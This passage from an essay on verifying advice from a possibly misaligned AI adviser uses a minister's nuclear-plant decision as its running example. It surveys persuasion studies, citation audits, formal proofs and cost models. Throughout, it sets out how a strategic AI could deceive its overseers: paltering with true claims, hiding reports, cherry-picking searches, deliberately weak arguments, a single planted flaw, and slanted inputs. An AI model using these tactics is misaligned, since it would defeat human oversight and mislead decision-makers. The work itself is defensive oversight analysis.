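In the financial scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative version and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, without explaining the discrepancy.) In scenarios about emotional problems, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Giving the model only a hidden goal had almost the same effect as giving it the goal and a list of tactics.

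These advisers were free to lie, but the one with the list of tactics seems to have seldom lied outright. In the financial scenarios, fabricated information made up 3.9% of its tactics, while diversion made up 23.1%. Participants could also read the descriptions of all four options. Of those who got financial advice from the manipulative version, 86.8% found it helpful and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though nobody asked them about one. The choices had no real consequences, and people may be more careful with their own money.

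A different experiment comes closer to the restriction because the researchers told the AI to use only accurate claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of these theories false. Standard GPT-4o, with permission to lie, raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. The researchers then told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims in its case for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and it raised belief by only 4.6 points. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

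That is a large improvement, but part of it came from the model not following its instructions. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it didn't try, and it often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. A misaligned adviser wouldn't hold back this way, so the conversations in which the model complied are the better guide. In those, it kept 64% of the effect it had when it was free to lie. This might somewhat overstate what true statements alone can do, because a few false claims remained and the model may have complied more readily when some suggestive facts supported the theory. Still, it suggests that limiting a willing persuader to accurate claims removes perhaps a third of its influence.

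Costello and colleagues call the technique paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The AI emphasised suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side so that they implied something untrue. Results from newer models also suggest that lying isn't essential. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points with 40.7% of its claims false, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points with 88.6% false. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and people who talked to it believed them less afterwards.

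### Why the number of claims matters

An adviser may persuade people through the number of claims it makes rather than through false ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. They gave the models various strategies, including telling stories and appealing to moral values. The most effective was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

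The models that made the most claims also tended to make less accurate ones, but the inaccuracy doesn't seem to be what made them persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. This is a problem for the restriction. Checking would have removed the persuasion if it had depended on false claims, but an adviser can produce true claims just as fast.

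In the follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders in text conversations. The experts included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours on issues they chose. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Even after the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, it still moved opinions 4.1 points more.

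Then the researchers slowed the AI down. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, but they limited it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, about 55 words every 92 seconds. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion between the experiment's conditions, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims they heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up.

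The minister has officials to check claims for her, which none of these participants had, so she would catch more of the false ones. But fact-checking wouldn't help her see how the claims had been selected. Among participants the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but the minister will probably have signed the decision by then.

### Demanding all the evidence

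The most obvious remedy is to ask for all the evidence instead of a selection. If the minister sees all twenty studies and k of them support the policy, the odds in its favour are (7/3)^(2k − 20), regardless of the adviser's preferences. With fourteen supportive studies, the odds are about 880 to 1.

An adviser can hide the twelfth inspection report by handing over the other eleven and calling them the complete file. Nothing in those eleven would reveal the omission, so the list of reports has to come from someone other than the adviser. If the nuclear regulator numbers every report in a public register, an official can see that number twelve is missing without knowing what it contains. Unravelling can then work again, because the minister knows a report is missing and can treat the gap as bad news until someone fills it. Where no such register exists, a ministry could start one for the kinds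 of decision it makes most often.

A complete file may be far too long to read, but an official who wants to know what the evidence shows overall can read a random sample from the list. If she draws five of the twenty studies by lot and all five are supportive, the 69-to-1 reading is right, because the adviser had no say in which five she read. Sampling works badly when one document matters more than all the others. If one report out of 400 describes a dangerous crack, a random sample of five will miss it almost 99% of the time. To find it, she needs something that searches the whole file, which again raises the problem of who does the searching.

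### Fixing the search rule in advance

The ministry can also decide how to search before anyone sees the results. It writes down the databases, search terms and date range, and what counts as relevant. The adviser then has to report everything that matches.

An adviser can try many reasonable-looking searches and report only the most convenient one. Suppose the inspection policy doesn't work, and each search turns up five different studies. Any one search has a 3% chance of finding at least four that support the policy, but an adviser that tries twenty searches has a 46% chance of getting at least one such result. It could then report that search in full, and an official who reran it would get the same list.

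The ministry should write the rule itself, because a language model may have been trained on much of the research and could propose a rule whose results it can predict. Ideally, officials would also run the search on their own computers and give the adviser only the results. The adviser could still misquote them, but misquotations are easier to catch than omissions because officials can check a quotation against its source.

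A fixed rule will miss some documents that an honest adviser would have found. The report about the crack, for example, might use a word that nobody thought to search for. The ministry can let the adviser add documents from outside the rule, as long as it lists them separately and the minister reads them as the adviser's own picks. These additions can be useful when they warn her of something she can then check, such as the crack, but five more supportive studies would be worth very little.

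### Commissioning opposing advisers

The minister could also ask one adviser to make the case for keeping the plant open and another to make the case for closing it. Each adviser then has a reason to show her evidence that the other would like to hide. This is attractive because she doesn't need to know in advance what evidence exists, as long as both advisers can find it.

But how much the minister learns from the contest depends on its rules. Suppose each adviser may cite five of the twenty studies on weld inspections. Whether or not the policy works, about three times in four both advisers will be able to find five that support their side. The two sets then cancel out exactly, because the example is symmetric, so she learns something only when one adviser can't find five. If each adviser may list every study on their side, she sees that there are fourteen against six and learns a great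 deal.

This complicates the lesson from the persuasion experiments, which was that limiting the number of claims removes much of the AI's advantage. The sensible compromise is probably to limit how much each adviser may argue but not how much evidence it may list. Even a strict limit on argument leaves an AI adviser with considerable influence, since the slowed-down AI still moved opinions by nearly ten points, about as much as the coached debaters did.

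Costello and colleagues came close to testing an opposing adviser. After GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the version where the model had no safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In a later experiment, corrections after the AI had argued against a theory left its effect intact, so people don't seem to have simply believed whoever spoke last. But the conditions were unusually favourable to correction, because the researchers knew which adviser had misled people and told them, and the second AI had specific falsehoods to rebut. An adviser that used only true statements would have left it much less to rebut.

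The remedy also depends on the two advisers having different goals. If both are copies of one model with the same hidden goal, telling one of them to argue for closure doesn't change that goal. It could argue badly on purpose, and the minister might conclude that there was no good case for closure. Debates between AIs before a human judge have the same problem. Models from different companies would be safer than copies, though similar training might still lead them to favor the same side.

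She would do better to find an opponent whose motives she already knows. An environmental group that has campaigned against the plant for years has good reason to look for the twelfth report, and it can use any AI it likes. The group may be as one-sided as the adviser, and its AI may be no more trustworthy, but once she has the report, her officials can check it.

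## Cited retrieval

To check an adviser's claim against a cited report, an official has to confirm that the report exists, the quotation is exact, the passage supports the claim, and the report is reliable. A simple program can do only the first two checks.

### How a system produces a cited answer

Suppose the minister asks whether inspectors have found serious defects in the plant's welds. Most AI search tools would use retrieval-augmented generation to answer. The system rewrites her question as search queries, such as "weld inspection crack". A search engine returns documents that might be relevant, and a ranking program scores them and keeps the best passages. A language model reads these passages with her question, writes an answer, and attaches a link to each claim.

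Something can go wrong at every step. If the queries leave out "corrosion", the search may miss the report that uses that word. The ranking program may discard the passage that matters most. The language model may merge two passages into a claim that neither makes, or put the wrong link on a correct claim. The links also don't list everything the system read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research that distinguishes the pages a system visits from the ones it cites.

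Some systems write the answer first and then look for links to cite. For an experiment on trust, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*) had ChatGPT write each answer, then ran a web search on its text to find links. This method isn't wrong in itself, but a search for pages that resemble an answer will tend to find pages that agree with it.

### The four checks

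- **Existence.** Does the cited source exist? A program can request the web address or look up the report number in a catalogue.
- **Quotation.** Do the quoted words appear in the source exactly as the adviser gives them? A program can search the text for them.
- **Support.** Does the passage back up the claim? This needs a reader. Another AI can flag doubtful cases, but someone has to look at the passage and decide.
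- **Reliability.** Does the source deserve to be believed? This also needs a reader, preferably one who knows who wrote the source and how they found out what it says. A program can help with parts of this, such as looking up whether a journal has retracted an article.

An exact quotation can still fail to support the claim. Suppose the inspection report says, "The cracks in welds 7 and 9 pose no immediate danger, provided that the operator replaces both welds before restart." The adviser claims that the welds are safe and quotes the sentence only up to the comma. A program that checks whether the quoted words appear in the report would accept this, but an official who read the whole sentence would reject it.

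### What the audits found

Language models have long invented references. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) recounts tests of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 in which the error rate fell from over 70% to under 50% as the models improved. On ALCE, an early citation benchmark, even the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers with citations. Connecting a model to a database doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the model can still garble a reference when writing it.

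Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited web pages exist by requesting every address that ten AI systems had cited in answers to a set of research questions. If an address didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no old copy, they counted it as invented. Depending on the system, they counted 3% to 13% of the addresses as invented, though some of these may have been real pages that the archive never saved. In total, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't work. (The abstract gives a total of 53,090 addresses, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269.)

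Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent, which searches repeatedly and then writes a long report, had the worst results. It gave 113 links per question, and 13.3% of them were made up. OpenAI's agent made up only 3.5% of its links, so a long report doesn't have to have such a high error rate, but a long list of references doesn't show that the work was careful.

Existence errors are also easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers. The share of links confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to under 1% for the other two models. The tool couldn't classify a further 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors, but most of those in a sample were live.

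Ensuring that a cited paper supports the claim is harder. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) collected 4,863 citations that AI agents gave while attempting unsolved biomedical questions. Only 0.7% led to no paper, but 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that didn't support the claim. One agent wrote that a vaccine was about 91% effective but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The figure was roughly correct, and the agent named the right trial, but an official who followed the link would have found nothing about it.

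The 15.9% figure is an AI model's judgement. A second model, from a different family, put it at 10.6%, and Jeong left the comparison with medical experts to later work. The gap between the two models is a good reason to keep a human reader for this check. Biomedicine may also have unusually few invented references, since Jeong cites another study that found that almost 54% of the references in AI-written mathematics were invented.

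Two other audits found many unsupported statements or irrelevant references. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined public AI search engines and research agents, using an AI judge that the team had validated against human raters. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems, and a large share of statements had no support in the sources the systems listed. *BizSage* (2026), which presents an AI tool for business research, checked the references in twenty outputs from each of several systems. About 40% of one competitor's valid references came from unrelated fields. The developers found no invented references in their own tool's output, though they had an obvious interest in that result.

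Much less is known about quotations. Rao and colleagues give examples of quoted text that doesn't appear on the cited page, but say the problem needs its own systematic study. The gap is surprising because exact quotation is among the easiest things for a program to test.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) rated 1,517 references from nine chatbots, using a standard checklist for judging sources. ChatGPT's references averaged 15.48 out of 20, and those of Hunyuan-TurboS, a Chinese model, averaged 11.65. An invented article could still score well for authority, because the raters judged authority from the details in the reference. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed more than 366,000 citations and found that AI search systems rarely cited low-credibility news sources. Users were no more satisfied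 with answers that cited more credible sources, so companies that train on user ratings have little reason to improve the sources their systems cite.

People make citation errors too. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) cites earlier research that found errors in about 20% of published citations. An AI that misattributes 10% to 16% of its claims may therefore be no worse than the academic literature, but the minister would be unwise to rely on either without checking the sources.

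### What people do with citations

Citations protect only people who check them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people working with AI systems that make mistakes. It distinguishes between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but only about a third examined checking. So when someone rejects a wrong answer, most of these studies don't show whether that person found the error or just disliked the answer.

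Studies that recorded clicks suggest that most people don't check cited sources. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed the browsing of 900 American adults for a month in 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on one of its sources in about 1% of visits. The researchers counted at most three sources per summary, so they probably missed some clicks. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people checked links in fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, even though hovering over a link counted as checking it.

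Citations make people trust an answer more, even when the citations are worthless. In an experiment with 4,927 participants, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to a representative sample of American adults. References raised trust, and broken or invented references raised it as much as valid ones. Ding and colleagues attached links taken at random from other people's questions. These raised trust less than relevant links did, but still more than having no links. People who checked the random links trusted the answers about as much as people who saw no links, so the added trust seems to disappear when people check.

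More trust would be harmless if sources also helped people reject wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do by asking 308 people difficult factual questions. Each person saw an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the AI's answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
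|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with unexplained wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Sources alone made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer whether it was right or wrong, and adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers. This fits Fok and Weld's theory that an explanation helps only if it lets someone verify the answer. It also suggests that the ministry could easily improve the adviser by having it show the passage without commentary.

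The protection is still modest. More than two-thirds of people accepted the wrong answer even with sources beside it, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Part of this gap may be due to existing differences between the people who chose to open sources and those who didn't. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, and a misaligned adviser might not provide such sources.

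General warnings to be careful had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. In one trial, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. Professional duty isn't enough either. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing AI-invented citations, and a public database listed 1,434 cases involving AI-invented material by May 2026. Anyone could have caught an invented court case by looking it up. The ministry therefore needs a procedure in which checks happen whether or not an official is suspicious.

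### When the adviser wants to mislead

A careless adviser makes all sorts of citation errors, but a strategic one would avoid those that a program can catch. It gains little from inventing an inspection report when a catalogue lookup can expose the invention, and the ministry could stop using the adviser after a single such discovery. A low rate of invented sources is therefore a sign of competence and very weak evidence about the adviser's goals.

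Spot checks are also much less useful when the adviser misrepresents a single passage. Suppose an answer contains 40 claims and an official checks five at random. If 15.9% of the citations are wrong, as in Jeong's audit, she has about a 58% chance of finding at least one error. If the adviser has misrepresented only the passage about the weld that matters, her chance of finding that error is 12.5%. She should check every claim that the decision depends on and use random checks for the rest.

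The adviser could also cite a web page that somebody planted. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published posts about a concept they had made up, and within seven days eight of ten AI search platforms had cited the posts. A citation like this can pass the first three checks, since the page exists, the words are on it, and they support the claim. Only the reliability check can catch it. The made-up concept was an easy case because no other page contradicted it, while a false story about a well-known nuclear plant would face more competition from other pages. The researchers don't claim that a publisher can reliably steer any answer it likes.

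A strategic adviser can deliberately look for the kind of planted page that an honest adviser can cite by mistake. It doesn't need to be able to publish anything itself, because commercial services already post material to influence AI answers. In both cases, officials reading the answer would see a working link and an accurate quotation.

Accurate but unrepresentative quotations are even harder to catch. An adviser that quotes only the eleven clean inspection reports passes all four checks, including reliability, so the ministry still needs to get a complete list of reports from someone else.

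### Cheaper checks for the inspection records

The plant's records suit cited retrieval because the ministry can decide in advance which documents the adviser can use. It could start by getting all twelve inspection reports directly from the nuclear regulator, putting them in a closed archive, and letting the adviser cite nothing else. This would keep out planted web pages. Officials would also need to judge each report's reliability only once, instead of each time the adviser quoted it.

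A closed archive is reliable only if the ministry controls what goes into it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who could add documents to such a collection corrupted the answers drawn from it. The ministry should therefore limit who can add files and log every change. A closed archive would also exclude outside evidence, such as a foreign regulator's warning about the same type of weld. The adviser could be allowed to mention that such a warning exists, as a lead, and an official could then get the document from the regulator and add it to the archive.

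Next, the ministry could require an exact quotation for every claim, with a report number and a page. A small program would look for those words on that page, reject the claim if they weren't there, and otherwise display the whole paragraph with the quotation highlighted. Showing the paragraph matters as much as matching the words, because it lets the official see the "provided that" without opening the report. Reports that exist only as scans would cause some false rejections, since software that reads scanned text makes mistakes, and somebody would have to check the image of the page.

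The ministry has to run this program itself. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, the models ran the link tester on their own answers, which worked for capable models that followed the results. A smaller model ran the tester but kept proposing links it had flagged, and a misaligned adviser could do the same on purpose. Trusting a program like this is quite unlike trusting a second AI, because the program can be simple enough for an official to read in full. The link tester is 83 lines long.

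An official reading the paragraphs at the pace of the people who saw three passages in Irons and colleagues' experiment could get through 40 claims in about 22 minutes. Inspection reports are more technical than the science articles in that experiment, so an engineer may need an hour or two, which is still little time for a decision about ten years of nuclear power. If the ministry's own program also picks a few passages about the same weld, the adviser doesn't control everything the engineer reads.

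Some claims reach the archive second-hand. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* proposes tools for provenance tracing, which follows a claim back through each document that repeats it to its original source. Suppose a ministry briefing says that the plant's welds are in good condition. It cites the operator's annual summary, which cites a 2019 test in which 12 of the plant's 60 welds were checked and passed. Each retelling made that finding sound broader. If each of three links in such a chain had a 10% chance of distorting its source, the claim would arrive intact only about 73% of the time. Tracing also shows when five documents that seem to agree all rely on the same test and so count as one piece of evidence.

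Forethought also proposes software to flag sentences that misrepresent the work they cite. This would help with a careless adviser. If the adviser is strategic, an official can use the flags to decide what to read first, but she still has to read the unflagged sentences.

Cited retrieval works best for claims that something is in the records. A single passage can support the claim "Inspectors found cracks in welds 7 and 9". But "Inspectors found no other cracks" depends on every page of all twelve reports, so no quotation can establish it unless an inspector wrote exactly that. The program can list every page that contains "crack", "flaw" or "corrosion" so that an engineer can read them all, but the adviser's statement that nothing else turned up should not count as evidence.

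An engineer who doesn't depend on the adviser for the answers should check whether the operator chose the inspectors, whether their equipment could detect a small crack, and whether they examined the welds most likely to fail.

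## Checkable arguments

The minister can learn from the inspection reports that two welds have cracks, but not whether repairing the plant would cost less than replacing it, because no inspector worked that out. She needs an argument for a conclusion that nobody has written down yet, and her officials need a way to test that argument.

How thoroughly people can check an argument depends on its form. A computer can check every step of a formal proof. It can also rerun a calculation, but it can't judge whether the inputs were reasonable. An informal chain of reasoning needs a human reader, and when the mistakes are too hard for that reader to find alone, an opponent can look for them.

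### Formal proof

A formal proof is written precisely enough for a program to check that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Many mathematicians write theorems and their proofs as code in a language called Lean. If the code adds no extra axioms and doesn't use the keyword "sorry", which lets an unfinished proof through, Lean accepts it only if every step is valid. Readers can then rely on the proof without trusting its author, even if it came from a misaligned adviser.

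A formal proof also greatly reduces what a person has to read. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from one of its models with a Lean proof for each. The document is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Someone who only wants to know whether the ten results are true can skip the arguments and read the formal statements and the definitions they rely on.

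Those statements still need careful reading. Suppose the adviser writes software for the plant's backup pumps and proves that the pumps start within ten seconds whenever the sensor reports low water. The proof may be valid, but the pumps will stay off if the sensor breaks. A misaligned adviser could also define "low water" as a reading below zero, which the sensor can't produce. The theorem would then hold even for software that never starts the pumps. An engineer should therefore write the statement and its definitions herself, before the adviser starts on the proof.

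### When the proof and the claim come apart

People seldom read Lean code. They read a paper or an announcement and take comfort from the fact that a Lean proof exists. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example of how this goes wrong. Take the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1.

ChatGPT was given a bad proof of a claim about a polynomial p(x) and asked to write that argument in Lean. The claim is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the proof factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT found the right factors and returned a valid proof without mentioning the correction. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might conclude that the original argument was sound.

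They found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI released a written paper and a Lean proof alongside the announcement. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean proof use different arguments to bound the effect of pressure and reach different bounds.

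Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A difference between the proofs matters little to someone who only needs the final theorem. But the Lean check never covered the paper's m + 4 bound, so the difference matters a lot to anyone who wants to reuse that bound.

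They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, even harder than Turing's halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. This rules out a method that works on every text, but a mathematician can still compare one paper with one file of code, which may take her months.

An announcement can also claim more than the proof establishes. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies modern particle physics, and described the result as part of another million-dollar problem. The proof was 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists at first kept it private while they checked it. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post written after the committee released the Lean code, points out that the official description of the problem excludes "weak existence" unless the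 solver also establishes further properties. The post argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence.

A follow-up post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, adds that the committee's assessments mostly checked whether the Lean code matched the written claims. It also objects to OpenAI's description of a related result as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", since the theory has no Higgs field. These posts are openly hostile to OpenAI, and a fair assessment would also need the views of the physicists on the committee. The disagreement is about what the theorem means, which Lean can't settle even if the proof has no mistakes.

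### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest test so far of whether people can check AI arguments in bulk began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts cover 372 "families" of results. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

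Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. If each of the 372 families has one main result, roughly 156 have a machine-checked proof and 216 do not. In Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about 50% of the results came out without full verification, though the two figures may count different things.

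Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that broke both the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting the statements of results. Fakti reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

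Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it is a poor measure of how many errors remain, because few people had read the manuscripts. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of them, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean checks will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell also expects more errors and thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

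Some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University had a similar reaction to some of the papers, though Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier AI papers did. For the minister, an informal proof that experts can't follow isn't a checkable argument, even if it's correct.

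Lee also asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, and its response described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". A bare verdict like that gives a mathematician no argument to check.

The way OpenAI chose the results is another reason for caution. It had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. If the model correctly solved 300 of them and produced a convincing but wrong proof for just 2% of the other 3,700, then 74 of its 374 apparent successes, about one in five, would be false. The 300 and the 2% are made up, but the example shows why Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Lean removes this worry for the proofs it has checked, since a wrong proof can't pass however many attempts the model makes.

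Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that even a checked proof may not be new or important. An earlier result by OpenAI's Astra model turned out to be less novel than it first seemed when mathematicians found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American. A company or adviser trying to look impressive can easily exaggerate the novelty or importance of a true theorem.

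### Calculations that anyone can rerun

Few of the minister's questions can be answered with a mathematical proof, but many involve a calculation. Rerunning the plant's cost model confirms that its results follow from its formulas and inputs, but not that the inputs are right or that the model includes every cost that matters.

Suppose that keeping the plant open requires €2 billion of repairs now and then saves €280 million a year for ten years, compared with buying the electricity elsewhere. Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, so the model reduces each year's saving by a discount rate d. The net benefit, in millions of euros, is

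280 × (1 − (1 + d)⁻¹⁰) / d − 2,000.

| Discount rate | Value today of the savings | Net benefit of extending |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | €2,388 million | €388 million |
| 5% | €2,162 million | €162 million |
| 8% | €1,879 million | −€121 million |

An adviser can choose a discount rate of 3% to favor keeping the plant open, or 8% to favor closing it. It can defend either choice, perhaps by justifying 3% with the government's low borrowing costs or 8% with the returns that private investors expect. The officials can rerun either model and get exactly the result the adviser reported, because the arithmetic is sound, but the choice of discount rate decided that result.

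The officials can deal with this fairly easily once they know to look for it. They can ask at what discount rate the answer changes, which here is about 6.6%. If the ministry would never use a rate that high, the choice of rate doesn't matter to the decision. If it might, the minister needs to judge the rate herself. Better still, the ministry could set the rate before it asks for a model, so that the adviser can't slant it.

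Slants are harder to notice when the adviser spreads them over several inputs. Suppose the yearly saving is the product of five numbers, such as the plant's output and the price of electricity, and the adviser makes each one 4% too generous. An official might accept each number as reasonable. Together, the five errors make the saving almost 22% too high, so the true figure is about €230 million a year. At a 5% discount rate, the apparent gain of €162 million is really a loss of about €220 million.

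Changing one input at a time might not reveal this. The officials should also move all the doubtful inputs in the unfavourable direction at once and see whether the conclusion still holds. Honest estimates tend to err in both directions, so five inputs that all err the same way are suspicious. But the officials can see that pattern only if they have their own estimates to compare with the adviser's.

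A cost model is also a program, and one from a misaligned adviser could do more than add up costs. The ministry should run it on an isolated computer. Officials should also try inputs the adviser hasn't seen, because code that gives the right results on known test cases can still fail on others.

### Chains of informal steps

Much of the adviser's output will be ordinary prose, such as an argument that the welds will last until the next inspection because the cracks are shallow and shallow cracks grow slowly. No program can reliably check such an argument, so a person has to read each step and decide whether it follows.

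Long arguments are fragile even when the adviser is honest. If an argument has 20 steps, and each is 95% likely to be right given the ones before it, there is only a 36% chance that every step is right. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. A reader who finds every step plausible can therefore easily be too confident in the conclusion.

Now suppose a misaligned adviser plants one flaw among the 20 steps. An official has time to check five of them, chosen at random, and spots a flaw nine times in ten when she reads the step that contains it. Her chance of catching it is

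5/20 × 0.9 = 22.5%.

If she checks 10 steps, the chance rises to 45%, and it reaches 90% only if she checks all 20. A second official who also checks all 20 would raise it to 99%, provided the two don't tend to miss the same flaws.

A clean spot check should therefore reassure her only slightly. If she initially thought there was a 10% chance of a planted flaw, finding nothing wrong in five steps lowers that chance to 7.9%, compared with 1.1% if she checks all 20 and finds nothing.

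Spot checks work much better on careless advisers. If four of the 20 steps contained flaws, the same five-step check would catch at least one about two-thirds of the time. Spot checks also work on an adviser that keeps cheating. If it planted one flaw in each of ten arguments, she would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. A strategic adviser might therefore argue honestly for years and save its single flaw for the decision on the plant. It would also put the flaw where her knowledge is weakest. If she recognises that kind of mistake only three times in ten, a five-step check catches it 7.5% of the time.

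As with citations, the ministry can rely on random checks for routine advice and have engineers read every step when the minister is about to commit billions. She can also ask for shorter arguments. Cutting an argument from 20 steps to 8 makes a full check practical, as long as the adviser doesn't pack several steps into one.

Even a full check of an argument establishes only that the conclusion follows from the premises. The premise that the cracks are shallow has to come from the inspection records, so it needs the same checks as a citation. The argument may not state the premise that nothing else is wrong with the welds.

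### Training models to write checkable arguments

Developers could train models to write arguments that are easier to follow. In one approach, prover-verifier training, a prover model writes solutions and a weaker verifier model judges them. The prover earns a reward when its solution is correct and the verifier accepts it. Developers can also reward a prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, then train the verifier to reject them.

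This approach needs problems with known answers, since otherwise nobody could tell which prover deserved its reward. It is therefore easier to apply to subjects like school mathematics than to questions about a power plant's future. The verifier is itself a small model, so an argument it can check may still be too long or too strange for an official to check, and she may miss flaws that it has learned to spot.

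Training a model this way can also make it less accurate, because it has to give up good solutions that the verifier can't follow. Suppose an adviser would answer 90 of 100 questions correctly without restrictions, but can explain only 75 of those answers well enough for an official to check. If the adviser is honest, the official would lose 15 correct answers by requiring checkable ones. She might lose much less if it is misaligned, since she had no way of knowing which of the 90 to believe, or whether it would be as accurate on questions that affected its goals.

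The loss isn't inevitable. A strong model could find an answer in whatever way works best, and then it or another model could write an argument for it. Something like this happened with the Yang–Mills proof. According to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations from the Lean code within hours of its release. The Navier–Stokes case is a warning about this method, since an explanation written separately from the proof may not match it.

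### Critics who point out flaws

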